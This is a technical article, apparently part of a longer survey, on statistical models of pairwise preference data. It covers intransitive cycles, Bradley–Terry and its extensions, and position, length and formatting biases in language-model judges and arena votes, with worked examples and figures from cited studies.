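If A beats B with probability $x \ge 1/2$, B beats C with probability $y \ge 1/2$, and A beats C with probability $z$, then three independent judgments form a cycle with probability $xy(1-z) + (1-x)(1-y)z$. This rate falls or stays level as $z$ rises. Strong stochastic transitivity requires $z$ to be at least as large as both $x$ and $y$, so if $x$ is the larger, the rate is highest at $z = x$, where it equals $x(1-x)$ and can't exceed 25%. A higher rate is evidence against all models that assume strong stochastic transitivity and independent judgments, but a lower rate alone rules out none of them.

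Weak stochastic transitivity allows a cycle rate of up to 50%, which occurs when A always beats B, B always beats C, and A beats C half the time. In Condorcet's example, drawing a random voter for each pair produces a cycle a third of the time, above the 25% maximum under Bradley–Terry. If one voter judges all three pairs, there are no cycles.

Repeating each comparison and taking the majority lowers the rate of cycles that arise by chance. With three independent votes per pair, the rate in the example drops from 11.25% to 4.4%. For equally preferred answers it stays at 25%, because the majority is still equally likely to favor either answer.

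### The direction of a cycle

The Bradley–Terry model makes the two directions of a cycle equally likely. Write $\ell_{AB}$ for the log-odds that A beats B. The probability of the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, divided by the probability of its reverse, is

$$\frac{p_{AB}\,p_{BC}\,p_{CA}}{p_{BA}\,p_{CB}\,p_{AC}} = e^{\ell_{AB}+\ell_{BC}+\ell_{CA}}.$$

Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds around a loop of comparisons sum to zero, so a cycle is equally likely in either direction. An excess of cycles in one direction is therefore evidence against the model.

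If A beats B and B beats C 75% of the time, but A beats C only 80% of the time, one vote on each pair produces a cycle in one direction with probability 11.25% and in the other with probability 5%. Detecting this imbalance with 80% power at the 5% level takes about 51 cycles, or about 310 votes on each pair. Estimating the three log-odds and adding them around the loop takes only about 200 votes per pair, because that test also uses the votes that don't form cycles.

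Like a nonzero loop sum, an excess in one direction doesn't show that the majorities form a cycle. The probit model also produces a small imbalance, a factor of 0.88 between the two directions when the first item beats the second 75% of the time and the second beats the third 75% of the time. The test requires repeated votes on the same three items. If a study judges thousands of different triples once each, "clockwise" can't be defined consistently across them, and opposite excesses can cancel out.

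### Splitting a vote table into scores and cycles

HodgeRank measures how much of a whole table of votes one score per item can explain. Xiaoye Jiang and colleagues introduced it in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2011). If $y_{ij}$ is the observed log-odds of $i$ over $j$, the method finds the scores that minimise

$$\sum_{i<j}\big(y_{ij}-(s_i-s_j)\big)^2.$$

When every pair has a result and equal weight, each score is simply the item's average log-odds against all the items, counting zero against itself. The score differences are one part of the table, and the leftovers are the cyclic part. For the example with rates of 75%, 75% and 80%, the split is:

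| Pair | Observed log-odds | Score part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.10 | 0.83 | +0.27 |
| B over C | 1.10 | 0.83 | +0.27 |
| A over C | 1.39 | 1.66 | −0.27 |

The cyclic part is a constant flow of 0.27 from A to B to C and back to A, which is a third of the loop sum of 0.81. Each item's residuals add up to zero, so the cyclic part is orthogonal to the score part, and their sums of squares add up to the sum of squares of the whole table. The cyclic part accounts for 5% of that total here. In Condorcet's example, it accounts for the entire total and every score is zero.

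If some pairs have no votes, the part of the preferences that a single set of scores can't explain splits in two. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a curl part, made up of loops of three items, and a harmonic part, made up of longer loops that can't be broken down into loops of three with the available votes.

Noise also ends up mostly in the cyclic part. A table of 20 models has 190 pairs but only 19 free scores, so if all the models were equal, about 90% of the variation would look cyclic. The share is lower when models differ. If win rates typically differ from 50% by 20 percentage points and each pair has 50 verdicts, noise alone makes about 9% of the variation cyclic. Huang and colleagues used 20 models and 50 verdicts per pair in their checks on MT-Bench, so their warning threshold of 20% allows for some noise. The same threshold would be far too strict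 with five verdicts per pair.

### Cycle rates for language-model judges

Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, tested three judges on questions that call for long answers. The judges ran at temperature zero, the setting with the least randomness, and the majority of three replies counted as the verdict. A triple consisted of three answers to one question, so averaging over questions couldn't create cycles. The table also shows how often each judge chose the answer that people preferred:

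| Judge | Triples that form a cycle | Agreement with human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 69.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.2% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.3% | 68.3% |

Jahan and colleagues give no chance rate, and they don't report the number of triples, so the percentages have no error bars. The chance rate depends on which triples they counted. They call a triple untestable if one answer wins both of the first two comparisons, because the third comparison can't then complete a cycle. If they left those triples out, coin tosses would give a cycle rate of 33%, not 25%. If they also left out triples in which one answer loses both, coin tosses would give 50%.

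All three judges are more consistent than coin tosses, but that is a weak test. If the rates cover all triples, a Bradley–Terry judge would match GPT-4o's 4.7% cycle rate by choosing the higher-ranked of two neighboring answers 84% of the time, and Gemini's 15.3% by doing so 70% of the time. Gemini's higher rate might therefore come only from weaker preferences between the same answers. Although the two judges' cycle rates differ threefold, their agreement with people differs by only about one percentage point.

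Answer order might explain some of the cycles. Jahan and colleagues illustrate the test with the pairs in the order A–B, B–C, C–A. A judge that always picked the first answer would prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is a cycle every time. The two judges with the most cycles were also the two whose accuracy fell when the answers swapped places.

Pokharel and colleagues measured cycles on a much larger scale. Three open models compared pairs of applicants for housing help, or pairs of patients arriving at an emergency department, and chose who should come first. Each group had 325 to 698 cases. The models judged a random 40% of the pairs, in random order, so all three pairs were judged in about 6.4% of triples, or roughly 360,000 to 3.6 million triples per group.

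They report the coefficient of consistency, which Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith introduced in 1940. If a judge compares every pair of $n$ items once, and item $i$ wins $w_i$ times, the number of cycles is

$$T = \binom{n}{3}-\sum_i \binom{w_i}{2}.$$

The formula works because every triple without a cycle has exactly one item that beats the other two, and item $i$ plays that part in $\binom{w_i}{2}$ triples. The coefficient is $\zeta = 1 - T/T_{\max}$, where $T_{\max}$ is the largest possible number of cycles, $n(n^2-1)/24$ for an odd number of items. For hundreds of items, $\zeta$ is about 1 minus four times the cycle rate, so it is close to 0 for coin tosses and equals 1 when there are no cycles. Converting the published coefficients back gives these cycle rates:

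| Group | Cases | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 distilled 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 325 | 1.8% | 4.1% | between 1.8% and 4.1% |
| Families | 698 | 3.4% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Young people | 561 | 2.1% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Emergency patients | 500 | 2.5% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

The coefficient accounts for chance only by comparing a judge with coin tosses. Pokharel and colleagues also argue that the judges don't behave like a Bradley–Terry model. In their simulations, which space items equally along the true order, the cycle rate falls rapidly as the number of items grows. On the real data, the rate stayed about the same as they sampled more cases.

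This contrast arises because each new item in the simulation extends the range of scores, so most triples soon contain items that are far apart in score. For the real data, Pokharel and colleagues drew random subsets from one fixed group. A random triple from a subset is also a random triple from the full group, so a judge's expected cycle rate doesn't change with subset size, even if the judge follows Bradley–Terry exactly. Their own simulation with 30 items and steps of 0.3 in log-odds gave $\zeta$ of about 0.86, or cycles in 3.9% of triples, well within the range of the real judges.

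Fewer cycles didn't reliably mean a more stable ranking. Llama had the fewest cycles in every group, but Qwen's rankings agreed most closely between two runs on different random pairs. Qwen's lead was clear for families, where the Kendall's tau between runs was 0.93 for Qwen and 0.88 for the other two, but it was less than 0.002 for young people and emergency patients. In simulations with $\zeta$ fixed at 0.5, the agreement between runs was about 0.55 with 20 items and 0.79 with 100, because each item in the larger set appeared in more comparisons.

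According to Pokharel and colleagues, *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found that judges' cycles are more common among items of similar quality. Chance alone would produce this pattern, as the table of Bradley–Terry rates shows. Xu, Ruis and colleagues also found that cycles on AlpacaEval make the ranking depend on the baseline, the one model that all the others are compared with. In Condorcet's example, C ranks above B if A is the baseline, A above C if B is, and B above A if C is. They therefore recommend comparing every model with every other.

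Ties can make a judge look more inconsistent than it is. When Huang and colleagues count cycles, they treat a tie as an arrow in both directions, so a prompt counts as cyclic if A ties with B, B ties with C and A beats C. A judge that gives each answer a single score can produce this result without any noise. If A, B and C score 1.6, 0.8 and 0, and the judge calls any difference below 1 a tie, then A ties with B, B ties with C and A beats C. Their filter therefore removes some prompts whose verdicts fit a Rao–Kupper model perfectly.

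### Why human cycle rates are scarce

All of those rates come from language-model judges. Counting cycles in human judgments requires votes comparing three answers to the same prompt, ideally from the same person. Each Arena vote compares only two answers to a prompt, so Arena data can reveal cycles only between models, after pooling votes across people and prompts.

Some other human datasets can't contain cycles because of how the data was collected. Most of the 1.3 million human preferences in LFQA-HP-1M come from SHP-2, a collection of Reddit and Stack Exchange comments. SHP-2 counts a comment as preferred over another if it appeared later but has a higher score. Every preference therefore points from a higher score to a lower one, so the preferences can't form a cycle. Slider ratings, as in the PRISM data, also put the answers shown on one screen in order. A low cycle rate in such data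 would result from the collection method, so it wouldn't be evidence about people.

### Language models' own choices

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) fitted a Thurstone model to language models' pairwise choices expressing their own preferences. In a Thurstone model, contradictory choices arise only from random noise.

Chawla and colleagues disagree with that treatment. They asked seven open-weight models to choose between all pairs of 50 items in each of four tasks:

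- which of two jokes is funnier
- which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, with dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment
- which of two American cities has more people
- which of two isotopes has the longer half-life

Each of the 1,225 pairs per task appeared in four wordings and both orders, with random labels for the options and repeated samples. Chawla and colleagues ranked the items by average win rate and then measured, for each triple in that order,

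$$\max\big(\max(p_{ij},p_{jk})-p_{ik},\,0\big).$$

The shortfall measures how far a triple of options falls short of strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the shortfall is 15 points when A beats C 60% of the time, and zero when A beats C 80% of the time. To allow for chance, the researchers estimated a rising curve from the data without fixing its shape, simulated choices from it, and compared the average shortfall in the real data with the average in the simulations. The real shortfall was significantly larger in nearly all cases. It remained significant at the 1% level for every model and task when each wording and order was tested separately, so differences between prompts don't explain it.

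This test gives better evidence than a raw cycle rate because it accounts for sampling noise and the shape of the curve. But data can fall short of strong transitivity without containing a cycle, and the simulations assume the same independent noise for every item. Suppose the average values of A, B and C are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 for A and 0.5 for B and C. Then B beats C 76% of the time, A beats B 60% of the time, and A beats C only 69% of the time. The majority preferences still fit the order A, B, C, but strong transitivity would require A to beat C at least 76% of the time. A Thurstone model with a separate noise level for each item could therefore fit some data that fail this test.

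Unequal noise can't produce an actual cycle, though, because the item with the higher average always wins more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues report a cycle in GPT-OSS 20B's choices. The model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

### Several orders in one model

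Chawla and colleagues explain such choices with a mixture Bradley–Terry model. A language model has several consistent orders, and each comparison draws one of them at random:

$$p_{ij} = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+(1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})\right].$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the probability of drawing order $k$, $\theta_{ik}$ is the score of item $i$ in that order, and $\alpha_k$ is that order's lapse rate. The paper summarises the weights as an effective number of orders, $\exp(-\sum_k \pi_k\log\pi_k)$, which is 1 if one order has all the weight and 3 if three orders share it equally. The estimates, with a maximum of five orders, were:

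| Who chose | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0* |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| People | 2.6 | | | |

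An asterisk marks a fit whose estimation didn't converge well. The values near 5 may also be inaccurate, because in simulations the method recovered the true orders reliably when there were up to four, but less well when there were five.

The human votes on moral dilemmas split into three orders. The first, with 59% of the weight, favors children and pregnant women and resembles the order fitted to Gemma 4. The second, with 26%, favors doctors, executives and people who obey the law. The third, with 15%, has no clear relation to Gemma 4's order. Because the votes come from many people, the split probably comes from averaging over people with different orders, as in Condorcet's example. But the fit draws a new order for each comparison, so it can't show which people hold which order.

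On factual questions, the orders seem to reflect errors more than values. DeepSeek-R1 put Denver, the 19th largest US city, 41st among the 50 cities in one order and third in two others, which had a combined weight of 41%. About 14% of the triples that included Denver violated strong transitivity, compared with 6% overall.

Chawla and colleagues tested the mixture on held-out pairs. It matched or beat both plain Bradley–Terry and a single order with lapses in most cases. The gains were largest on moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent on jokes and city populations. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to jokes and city populations having close to one order, but their table lists up to 4.9 orders for city populations, so a high number of orders doesn't guarantee better predictions.

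The mixture also leaves some contradictions unexplained. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit found only one order, even though the transitivity test had rejected a single order with independent noise. The kind of correlated noise that makes choices between near-copies more decisive could explain some of these cases, and Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish it from several orders. Win rates alone don't show whether a model holds one order throughout a conversation. Asking for all three choices of a triple in the same conversation would test this directly, because a model that holds one order should produce few cycles except those caused by noise.

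### Models that allow cycles

The blade-chest model, which Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims published in 2016, gives each item two lists of numbers, a blade $b_i$ and a chest $c_i$. In one version the log-odds that $i$ beats $j$ are

$$b_i\cdot c_j - b_j\cdot c_i,$$

so an item does well if its blade matches its opponent's chest. With one number in each list, this is the expression that Tang and colleagues tested on Arena.

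The general preference model applies the same idea to answers. A network turns each answer into a list $v_i$ of $2d$ numbers, and the log-odds are

$$v_i^\top W v_j, \qquad W^\top = -W.$$

A matrix with this property is skew-symmetric, so swapping the two answers reverses the sign of the score. The two win probabilities therefore always add up to 1, and an answer compared with itself gets even odds. The blade-chest formula is the case where $v_i$ contains the blade followed by the chest. Bradley–Terry is the case where $v_i = (s_i, 1)$, because $s_i\cdot 1 - 1\cdot s_j$ is the score difference. A network that reads two answers together can also represent cycles, but it has to run once for every pair, while the general preference model processes each answer only once.

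With $d = 1$ each answer is an arrow in a plane, and the log-odds are the product of the two arrows' lengths and the sine of the angle from one to the other. Three arrows 120 degrees apart form a cycle, but no fourth arrow can beat all three. The arrows that any one arrow beats all lie within half a turn of it on the same side, so they beat one another in order of their angles and cannot form a cycle.

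Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that a cycle with an answer that beats all its members requires $d$ above 1, and that for any fixed $d$ some cycles leave no room for such an answer. They therefore add an ordinary score:

$$\text{log-odds} = r_i - r_j + v_i^\top W v_j.$$

An answer that beats everything can then have a high $r$. The sum resembles HodgeRank's split into scores and cycles. The two parts separate cleanly only if the vectors average to zero, which the design assumes but the training doesn't enforce. The reported gains are on reward-model benchmarks and in later training, so they don't show whether the model predicts held-out human votes better.

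Bakshi and colleagues made that comparison on Arena. Their general preference model, which has four extra numbers per chatbot, was one of the flexible models that gained at most 0.2 millinats per vote and did worse than plain Bradley–Terry on unseen pairs. They chose its penalty on large values using separate validation votes. Choosing it on the test votes instead, which unfairly favours the flexible models, changed their gains by at most 0.4 millinats.

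A small gain might understate the amount of cyclic structure, because estimating the extra parameters introduces error. On the 2024 log, the model had 516 extra parameters and about 1.4 million training votes, which adds roughly 0.2 millinats of estimation error per vote. Capturing all the cyclic structure that such a model can represent would therefore improve the fit by at most about 0.4 millinats per vote, equivalent to correcting an error of around 1.4 percentage points in every win rate.

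Tang and colleagues' forecasts also support this, since Elo2k predicted outcomes better than Elo for Hearthstone but not for Arena. A cycle term is therefore worth adding when the items have strong matchup effects and many contests. Arena's pooled votes cover many contests but lack strong matchup effects.

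## Position and presentation effects

Plain Bradley–Terry and models that add cycle terms both give an answer the same chance of winning whether it appears first or second. But position often affects the choices of language-model judges, and ignoring this effect reduces predictive accuracy far more than any misfit found in Arena votes. Length and formatting can also win votes, and a model with one score per chatbot counts those votes as quality.

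### Adding an order term

The home-advantage term from sport, which Yan traces to the statistician Alan Agresti, adds one number to the formula. If item $i$ appears first, its log-odds against $j$ are

$$s_i - s_j + b,$$

and if it appears second they are $s_i - s_j - b$. Of two equally good answers, the first wins with probability $e^b/(1+e^b)$, which is 62% when $b$ is 0.5 and 82% when $b$ is 1.5. A negative $b$ favours the second answer.

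Comparing the same two answers in both orders separates the order term $b$ from the score gap. Suppose A wins 80% of the time when it appears first and 50% when it appears second. A's log-odds are then 1.39 and 0. Half their sum is the score gap, 0.69, and half their difference is $b$, also 0.69. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *BayesJudge* that this works even when the judge may call a tie, and that a single order can't separate the judge's preference from its position effect.

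Many judges return only a verdict, with no probability. The order term can still be estimated by counting the pairs in which the verdict follows the position. Let $N_1$ be the number of pairs in which the first answer won in both orders, and $N_2$ the number in which the second answer won in both. Under the model, the expected ratio for any pair is

$$\frac{\sigma(d+b)\,\sigma(-d+b)}{\sigma(-d-b)\,\sigma(d-b)} = e^{2b},$$

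where $d$ is the score gap. The gap cancels, so $b$ is about half the logarithm of $N_1/N_2$. With 30 pairs of the first kind and 10 of the second, $b$ is 0.55.

If a coin toss sets the order, logistic regression can estimate $b$ along with the scores, so an analyst doesn't need both orders for every pair. But if every chatbot appears before the same baseline, the votes can't separate $b$ from the baseline's score, although the ranking of the other chatbots is unaffected. If A always appears before B, and both always appear before C, $b$ can be estimated only by assuming the product rule. The earlier rates of 75%, 75% and 80% would then give an order term of 0.81, even if position had no effect and the votes just didn't follow the product rule.

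### What happens when the term is left out

Randomizing the order removes the advantage of appearing first, but it does not remove the effect on the scores. With each order equally likely, an answer with a true lead of $d$ wins with probability

$$m(d) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(d+b)+\sigma(d-b)\big].$$

This curve is symmetric, because $m(-d) = 1 - m(d)$, and equal answers still split 50–50. But it is flatter than the logistic curve. The log-odds of $m$ have a slope at $d=0$ of

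$$4\,\sigma(b)\big(1-\sigma(b)\big) = 1-D^2, \qquad D = 2\sigma(b)-1,$$

where $D$ is the share of equal pairs in which the first answer wins minus the share in which the second wins. For a true lead of 1, the win rates are:

| Order term $b$ | First answer wins, equal pair | Win rate, true lead of 1 | Lead implied by that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 73.1% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 72.0% | 0.94 |
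| 1.0 | 73.1% | 69.0% | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 81.8% | 65.1% | 0.62 |
| 3.0 | 95.3% | 55.1% | 0.20 |

A small order term does little harm, but the damage grows quickly. At $b=1.5$, a lead of 174 Elo points looks like 108.

The flattened curve also breaks the product rule slightly. At $b=1.5$, if A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, A beats C 79.7% of the time, but applying the product rule to the two 65.1% rates gives 77.7%. If voters had a strong position effect, the random swaps in Tang and colleagues' tests would not quite restore the Bradley–Terry model. The averaged curve still rises, so if every pair meets equally often, better chatbots still have more wins and the ranking stays the same.

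The same flattening can occur when the first position has no overall advantage. Suppose the order term is +1.5 for half the pairs and −1.5 for the other half. The first answer then wins half the votes between equal answers, and a single fitted $b$ would be about zero, but an answer with a lead of 1 still wins only 65.1% of the time. One order term per judge corrects only for a consistent position preference.

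### When one model appears first more often

Without randomization, the position effect goes straight into the scores. Suppose X and Y are equally good, and X appears first in more than half of their comparisons. A Bradley–Terry fit without an order term would give X these leads, in Elo points:

| X appears first | Lead with $b=0.5$ | Lead with $b=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 17 | 44 |
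| 70% | 34 | 90 |
| Always | 87 | 261 |

A modest imbalance in order can therefore reverse the ranking of two chatbots with close scores. Balancing how often each chatbot appears first and second overall isn't enough to prevent bias. If A always appears before B and after C, it can appear first in half of its comparisons, but B's score will still be too low and C's too high.

More comparisons don't remove the error caused by ignoring presentation order. In a simulation, Yan always listed the lower-numbered of two items first and compared each pair once. When the fitted model left out the order term, the largest error in the scores grew rapidly with the size of that term and did not fall as the number of items increased. When the model included the term, the error barely changed.

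### How often judges change their verdicts

Researchers usually measure position effects by swapping two answers and counting how often the judge's choice changes. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, did this for four small open models on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs with reference labels:

| Judge | Flips, 534 JudgeBench pairs | Flips, 1,802 MT-Bench pairs |
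|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 50.4% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 31.5% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 37.3% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.3% | 19.2% |

The judges ran without random sampling, and repeating the same order for 100 pairs changed no verdicts, so the change in order caused the flips. The judges' verdicts in the original order matched the reference on 60–69% of pairs that didn't flip, but 47–51% of pairs that did. A flip rate doesn't show which position the judge favoured, or whether it favoured the same one each time.

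A very high rate of changed verdicts when the two answers are swapped implies a consistent preference for one position. If a judge has no position effect and its two verdicts are independent, its verdict changes at most half the time, or two-thirds of the time if ties count as a separate verdict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared 1,120 answer pairs in both orders and found inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3 4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. The Llama 3 8B rate is above both limits, so chance alone can't explain it.

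The direction of position bias also varies between judges. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) swapped the answer order in 500 pairs for each of three judges and found a small preference for the second position in DeepSeek and Qwen, but a first-position preference in Nemotron that dominated its verdicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that the first answer won the majority on 21 of 29 questions with GPT-4o-mini and 17 of 29 with GPT-4.1-mini. That gap of four questions is well within chance, though the paper treats it as a difference between judges.

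Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, give the widest range of estimates. They used repeated verdicts on identical answers in both orders from 18 judges, 15 of which favoured the first answer. These are some of the results:

| Judge | Picks the first of two equal answers | Slope near equal quality if position is left out ($1-D^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 47% | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo | 56% | 0.99 |
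| GPT-OSS 120B | 59% | 0.97 |
| Qwen3 235B | 63% | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74% | 0.77 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 89% | 0.38 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14% | 0.49 |

Three other models picked the first of two equal answers at least 95% of the time. One of them, a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, chose the first answer in more than 99% of its verdicts on swapped pairs.

Position effects may also depend on the task format. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), a judge ranked five answers at once in 15,000 trials. The answer in each position ranked first in 17.9% to 22.4% of trials, close to the 20% expected without a position effect.

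### Close answers flip more often

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), GPT-4 compared pairs of answers in both orders, and its judgments were inconsistent on 32.5% of questions for GPT-3.5 and Claude v1, two models of similar strength. The figure was 26.2% for GPT-3.5 and Vicuna 13B, and 1.2% for GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA 13B.

This doesn't necessarily mean position has a stronger effect on close pairs. If the order term were 1.5 for every pair, a judge would flip on 70% of equal pairs but only 19% of pairs with a score gap of 3, because the better answer in those pairs usually wins from either position. A study would have to estimate $b$ separately for close and distant pairs to show that the order term itself is larger for close ones.

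*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compared a Flash model with its weaker Flash-Lite version, ten times in each order with each of two judges, and the same model won overall every time. The paper notes that a clear difference in quality could hide a position effect that would matter for near-ties.

### Averaging the two orders

A common remedy is to judge each pair twice and average. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, do this before every Bradley–Terry fit. If $p_{ij}$ is the judge's probability for $i$ when $i$ appears first, and $p_{ji}$ its probability for $j$ when $j$ appears first, they use

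$$p'_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(p_{ij} + (1-p_{ji})\big).$$

The two averaged probabilities for a pair now add up to 1, so neither answer gains from its position. But the score gaps still shrink, because this is the same average as $m(d)$. With a true lead of 1 and an order term of 1.5, $i$ has a 92.4% chance of winning in first position and 37.8% in second. The average is 65.1%, which implies a lead of 0.62. Averaging the log-odds of 2.5 and −0.5 instead gives the true lead of 1. This method requires the judge's probabilities, and the result is unstable when they are extreme.

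For a single judge, the shrinkage affects the score gaps more than the ranking. It matters more when several judges are combined. BT-σ, the model Qian and colleagues propose, divides the score gap by a number $\sigma_k$ for each judge $k$, with larger values for less reliable judges. Like unreliability, a strong position effect flattens a judge's averaged probabilities, so the fit can assign a large $\sigma_k$ to an otherwise reliable judge. Averaging might still improve the ranking, but Qian and colleagues average before all their Bradley–Terry fits, so comparing those fits doesn't show how much it helps.

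### OSCAR

Liu and colleagues instead keep the original order of every comparison and estimate the position effect for each judge. If judge $k$ sees answer $a$ first and answer $b$ second, the log-odds for $a$ in OSCAR are

$$\gamma_k(s_a-s_b) + \beta^{\text{pos}}_k + \beta^{\text{len}}_k L + \beta^{\text{fam}}_k F.$$

Here $\gamma_k$ is the judge's sensitivity, meaning how strongly its verdicts respond to a score gap, and $\beta^{\text{pos}}_k$ is its order term. $L$ compares the two answers' lengths on a logarithmic scale. $F$ is 1 if only the first answer comes from the judge's own model family, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. Ties count as half a win.

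Estimating the family term requires judges from outside the families being ranked. If two families of chatbots are judged only by members of those families, an increase in one family's scores can be offset exactly by changes in the judges' family terms, so quality can't be separated from favouritism using the verdicts. Adding a judge from a third family solves this.

To test whether position effects lower estimated sensitivity as the formula predicts, they estimated scores and position effects on 594 questions, then fitted each judge's sensitivity on 198 others, with and without the order term. Adding the term raised sensitivity for 14 of the 15 judges with usable estimates, including Llama 4 Scout, which rose from 0.36 to 0.67. The ratio of the estimate without the term to the estimate with it followed $1-D^2$ closely, with a correlation of 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. Most of that correlation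 probably comes from a few judges, because the formula predicts a reduction of 13% or less for 11 of the 15. Averaging the two orders didn't solve the problem, since Llama 4 Scout's sensitivity was still only 54% of its value with the order term.

These figures matter to anyone who drops judges with low sensitivity, because adding the order term changed which judges ranked as the three least sensitive in three of the four datasets. On UltraFeedback, Mixtral 8x7B moved from 19th to 15th of 20. Position bias does make a judge's verdicts less informative, but a fit without the order term overstates the loss. A judge with $D=0.8$ picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time, and each of its verdicts on close pairs carries 36% of the information of one from an unbiased judge with the same sensitivity. Without the order term, the judge's estimated sensitivity falls to 36% of its true value,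 which implies that its verdicts carry only 13% of the information.

Adding the order term reduced log loss on held-out prompts by 84 to 141 millinats per verdict, or 14–23%. That is at least a hundred times the estimated misfit of 0.8 millinats in the 2024 Arena votes, partly because the panels include judges that nearly always pick one position. Adding length and family terms together clearly reduced log loss further only for judgments of Chatbot Arena conversations, by 7 millinats.

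On MT-Bench, Liu and colleagues compared the language-model judges' rankings with 1,689 human votes on the same answers. Without an order term, the judges' ranking placed Claude v1 above GPT-4. Adding the term moved GPT-4 to first place, and the order of all six models then matched a Bradley–Terry fit to the human votes. The correction swapped only one neighbouring pair, so this is modest evidence that it improves rankings. Predicting the individual human votes is a stronger test. The order term reduced log loss by 8.3 millinats per vote (95% interval 2.2 to 14.0), and the length and family terms gave no further improvement.

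In simulations with 10,000 verdicts, OSCAR identified the best of eight candidates in 96 of 100 runs, compared with 12 for a model that adjusted only for length. These simulations favour OSCAR because the verdicts follow its own formula and the wordier answer appears first 85% of the time. They also show that more data can make a wrong model more misleading. For the model without position, length or family terms, the share of 95% intervals that contained the true win rate fell from 55% to 36% as the number of verdicts rose from 1,000 to 10,000.

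### Left and right in human votes

Human voters may have position effects too, but there seems to be no published estimate for Arena's votes. The best available figure comes from Compar:IA, a French government arena that shows two anonymous answers side by side. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,113 of its French votes, excluding ties, and found that the model labelled A won 49.94% of them.

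The 95% interval for A's win rate runs from about 49.7% to 50.2%, so the order term is between −0.013 and 0.008, or at most about 2 Elo points either way. If A is always the answer on the same side of the screen, any average advantage for that side is tiny. But Zilinskas and colleagues describe the result as consistent with the "balanced construction" of the published dataset. If that construction shuffled the labels, nothing about left and right could be inferred from a 50% win rate. Position effects that favour the left on some prompts and the right on others would also not show up in the overall rate.

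### Length and formatting as omitted terms

An analyst can treat an answer's length and formatting much like its position, by adding a term for each feature:

$$s_i - s_j + \sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta_f,$$

where $\Delta_f$ is the difference between the two answers on feature $f$. Unlike similarity in wording, which makes a vote more decisive whichever answer is better, a formatting term favours the answer with more formatting.

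Randomizing the order can't cancel style effects, because a chatbot's style is the same on either side of the screen. If the model has no style term, the style advantage becomes part of the chatbot's score. Estimating the advantage separately requires chatbots whose answers vary in style. If one chatbot always used the same amount of bold text and another always used none, the effect of bold text would be indistinguishable from a difference in quality.

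On Compar:IA, Zilinskas and colleagues estimated how much each feature raises the odds of winning for a difference of one standard deviation. All the figures take into account which models wrote the answers:

| Feature | Alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7%* |
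| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8%* | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | | | +16.8% |

An asterisk marks an estimate that isn't statistically significant in its fit. The last column uses 127,092 votes, because some answers lacked a language measure. The estimate for bold text falls by more than half from the first column to the last, because longer answers also tend to have more bold text, headers and lists. By the last column's estimate, one standard deviation more bold text corresponds to about 18 Elo points, or a 52.6% win rate against an otherwise equal answer.

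Bold text also mattered less in longer conversations. In the formatting-only model, bold text raised the odds by 30.1% when the user voted after one message and by 7.4% after several. Users choose whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations may differ in other ways. The estimate also varied by task, from +38.9% for advice to −11.8% for translation, although the interval for translation included zero.

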